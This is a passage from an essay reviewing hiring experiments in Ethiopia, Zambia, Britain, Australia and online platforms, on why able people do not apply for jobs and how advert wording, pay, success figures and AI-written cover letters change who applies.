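Qualified women held back on Upwork but not in the Behavioural Insights Team's trial, possibly because only the Upwork freelancers risked losing one job by applying for another. They could apply for only one of two jobs, which paid $70 and $150. Someone who felt sure of getting the $70 job should have applied for the $150 one only if they thought they had at least a 47 per cent chance (70/150) of getting it. Even a capable person could reasonably doubt that. In the other trial, people gave nothing up by saying they would apply, so even a small chance of getting the job was a reason to say yes.

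The two studies also set different standards for being well qualified. People in the British trial needed only above-median everyday work experience, whereas freelancers in the other study needed a high test score. Employers may find the same difference between ordinary vacancies and specialist jobs. The British trial also included an advert that described specific behaviours instead of general skills, to make the requirements clearer. Participants did not find it any clearer, and it was much longer and made people less willing to apply.

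Coffman and colleagues describe a large trial by Lisa Abraham and Alison Stein that made job requirements sound easier rather than clearer. The trial removed optional requirements from job adverts and softened the wording of the rest, and more people applied. With the original adverts, the women who applied were significantly more skilled than the men, which suggests that the women had held themselves to a higher standard. With the softer adverts, this difference was no longer significant.

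### Paying people to apply

Most of these experiments compared women with men. An employer also needs to know whether people who don't apply are better or worse candidates than those who do. Abebe, Caria and Ortiz-Ospina (2021), in *The Selection of Talent*, tested this in Ethiopia by offering some jobseekers a small payment to apply and telling others about a higher wage. The trial ran in Addis Ababa in 2016 and 2017, with 4,689 jobseekers and a vacancy for a clerical job (J-PAL, *Attracting Talented Workers by Reducing Application Costs in Ethiopia*).

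Both the higher wage and the payment for applying improved the quality of the applicants. A higher wage would be expected to attract better people, but the payment for applying did not make the job itself more attractive, so it must have brought in able people who wanted the job but would otherwise not have applied.

Abebe and colleagues estimate that applying was expensive for these jobseekers, especially for the more able ones. They attribute this difference to which people are still looking for work. Presumably, able people who can easily afford to apply find jobs quickly, so the able people who remain are often those who find applying difficult. In that case, the able people who did not apply may have judged their own skill accurately.

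In a second experiment, the researchers found that local recruiters underestimated how much such payments would help.

### Trials that advertised careers or success rates

The rewards an advert emphasises can also change who applies. *Losing Prosociality in the Quest for Talent* (Ashraf and colleagues, 2020) describes a trial in Zambia that varied the posters for a new health job in the civil service. In some districts the posters gave helping the community as the main benefit, while in others they emphasised career advancement and presented doctors and nurses as colleagues. The entry requirements were the same everywhere.

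*Losing Prosociality in the Quest for Talent?* examined whether the promise of a career would attract able people who cared less about helping others. The promise attracted less public-spirited applicants, but only among the less talented. The additional applicants who were good enough to be hired were more talented and cared just as much about others. They also performed better in the job and delivered more services. Able people had apparently stayed away because they had better prospects elsewhere, or thought they did.

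A British trial changed what people believed about success in the job. For *Breaking Gender Barriers*, Delfino (2021) worked with an organisation that recruits social workers, most of whom are women. In 2017, 5,417 people registered an interest, of whom 1,013 were men. Most received an invitation to apply that included a photograph of a male or female social worker and a statement that either 66 or 89 per cent of an earlier group of recruits had received one of the top two grades for their work with families. Both figures were true, but they came from different sets of the organisation's records.

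The photograph made no difference to how many men applied, but the figures did. Of the men who read the higher figure, 52 per cent applied. The share was 7 points higher among those who read the lower one, which is perhaps not what most employers would expect. The men who applied after reading the lower figure were also better candidates. About 16 per cent of them received a job offer, compared with 10 per cent of those who had read the higher figure. The recruiters did not know which message anyone had seen.

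Delfino then followed the men who took the job. Over two years, those who had read the lower figure averaged 4.8 percentage points higher on the tests social workers must pass, and they were no more likely to leave. Only 43 men accepted offers in the trial, so the size of this difference is uncertain. The results for applications and job offers, which are based on larger numbers, are in the same direction.

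A separate survey helps to explain the result. Men who read that 89 per cent had done well expected to rank equally high whether they rated their own ability above or below average. Among men who read that 66 per cent had done well, those with low self-ratings expected to do worse. Reading that almost everyone succeeds seems to have reassured men with low self-ratings, while reading that many do not seems to have given men a reason to consider their own ability. *Bridging the gender gap* (Delfino, 2024) suggests that talented men also saw more room to make a difference.

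This finding depends on people's self-ratings being at least roughly right. The message that attracted confident men raised the quality of the applicants, but it should have lowered it if the weaker men had been the more confident ones.

The messages had different effects on women. The success figures did not change how many women applied, but women who saw a photograph of a man were less likely to apply than those who saw one of a woman. An employer that redesigns an advert to attract one group should therefore check how it affects other groups.

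### Applying again after a rejection

People who reach the final round for a job and are rejected have good evidence that they are close to the required standard. In *Closing the Gender Gap in Re-Applications for Senior Roles*, Bohnet, Chai and colleagues studied 1,386 such people at a large public employer in Australia in 2018 and 2019. A random third heard nothing more after the rejection. Another third received an email saying that fewer than one in five applicants got this far, that most people apply several times before they succeed, and that the employer would like them to try again.

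The remaining third received the email and then a phone call from a staff member, who pointed out suitable vacancies. The caller also told women that the employer was committed to having more women in senior roles. The table shows how many people applied for another senior role within six months.

| After the rejection | Women who applied again | Men who applied again |
|---|---|---|
| No further contact | 41.0% | 59.5% |
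| Encouraging email | 45.4% | 50.9% |
| Email and phone call | 51.9% | 54.1% |

(The paper also gives 40.0 per cent for women who heard nothing further, but its other figures imply 41.0.)

Both approaches almost closed the gap between women and men. The phone call led more women to try again, while the email had no clear effect on women and reduced the share of men who tried again. Bohnet and colleagues suggest that men may have read the email as a standard message sent to everyone and concluded that they would face more competition next time.

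If a lack of confidence had been the main obstacle for these women, an email telling them how well they had done should have helped more. The phone call offered practical help and signaled that the employer wanted women, so it may have worked for reasons other than raising confidence. The researchers' only measure of skill was that everyone had reached the final round. The call brought back plausible candidates, but they may have been no better than the finalists who stayed away.

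### Waiting for someone better to apply

People in the effective altruism movement, who try to do as much good as they can with their money and careers, sometimes give another reason for not applying. They assume that someone better will apply, or that they would be only slightly better than whoever got the job instead. If the better candidates think the same way, the employer may hear from none of them. This resembles the bystander effect, in which each witness to an emergency assumes that somebody else will help.

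A simple calculation shows how this could happen among sensible people. Suppose ten equally capable people want a charity to fill a post and do not mind which of them gets it. For each of them, applying costs one-twentieth of what they think filling the post is worth. A person who is sure that somebody else will apply has no reason to bother. The group is in balance when each person sees a 1 in 20 chance that none of the other nine will apply. If q is each person's chance of staying away, then

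q⁹ = 0.05, so q ≈ 0.72

Each person then applies 28 per cent of the time, and the chance that the charity gets no applications is q¹⁰, or about 4 per cent. But if the ten differ in skill without knowing it, the most skilled person will still apply only 28 per cent of the time.

The argument applies only to people who care more about the post being filled than about getting it themselves, which is rare outside charities and public service. If people had a fair idea of how they ranked, only the weaker ones would stay away, and the employer would lose little. Only the charity can compare the candidates, because they have never met each other, so someone unsure of their rank often does better to apply and let the charity decide.

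Support for the argument among real candidates is mostly anecdotal. Recruiters in the movement hear such remarks, but these can't show how many good candidates stay away for this reason or whether those candidates are better than the people who apply. The closest large experiment gives the argument little support. Tufts University's *Telling job seekers how many other people have applied increases applications* (2018) describes a study of 2.3 million LinkedIn users by the economist Laura Gee. Showing people how many others had applied for a job made them more likely to apply, whether the number was high or low. If people usually left jobs to others, a high number should have put them off. But most LinkedIn users want a job for themselves, and the number of applicants doesn't show how good those applicants are.

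### When applying costs almost nothing

People also fail to apply for reasons that have little to do with their chances. Marginal Revolution's *Small steps toward a much better world, job search edition* (2023) quotes the results of an experiment that made it mentally easier to start an application on a job platform in Pakistan. Applications rose by 600 per cent. The extra applications brought roughly the same return as the others, though one might expect a lower return if people had already applied for their best prospects. The researchers think that many jobseekers were putting off even promising applications.

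AI systems can now write a cover letter in seconds, which removes much of the remaining effort of applying. The trials in Ethiopia, Zambia, Britain and Australia predate these systems, so they are only indirect evidence of how AI will change who applies. If able people stay away because applying is laborious, as in Ethiopia, AI should bring some of them in. But it also makes applying easier for everyone else. The quality of the pool will improve only if the new applicants are better, on average, than those who already applied.

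AI could also make written applications less informative. As an invented example, suppose that 30 per cent of applicants are skilled, and that 60 per cent of the skilled and 20 per cent of the unskilled can write a good letter themselves. Then 56 per cent of good letters come from skilled applicants. If AI raises the two rates to 90 and 85 per cent, that share falls to 31 per cent, hardly better than the 30 per cent expected from choosing at random. The same reasoning applies to self-ratings that applicants ask AI to phrase impressively. An employer would then learn more from a short supervised test.

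Making application letters easier to write does not help Beth, who thinks the hiring standard is higher than it is. She needs the employer to state the standard.

### Which barriers deter able people

The best evidence that a barrier keeps out able people in particular comes from the Ethiopian trial, where the barrier was the cost of applying. Better options elsewhere also matter, since higher pay in Ethiopia and the promise of a career in Zambia both attracted more talented applicants. An employer that wants stronger candidates can lower the cost of applying or offer better pay or career prospects without knowing how candidates rate themselves.

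Vague requirements seem to deter some qualified women in fields associated with men, and the larger follow-up is stronger evidence of this than the handful of applications on Upwork. The benefit of clearer requirements is less certain for men.

Self-doubt is harder to separate from the other reasons qualified people do not apply. On Mechanical Turk, women doubted their chances more than equally skilled men did but were not significantly less willing to apply. In the British trial with the imaginary job, the difference in confidence appeared only among less qualified people, and in Australia an email designed to build confidence did not clearly bring women back. Some able people surely stay away because they underrate themselves. But employers who try to reassure them may mostly attract weaker candidates, as the message that nearly everyone succeeds seems to have done among men applying for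 social work.
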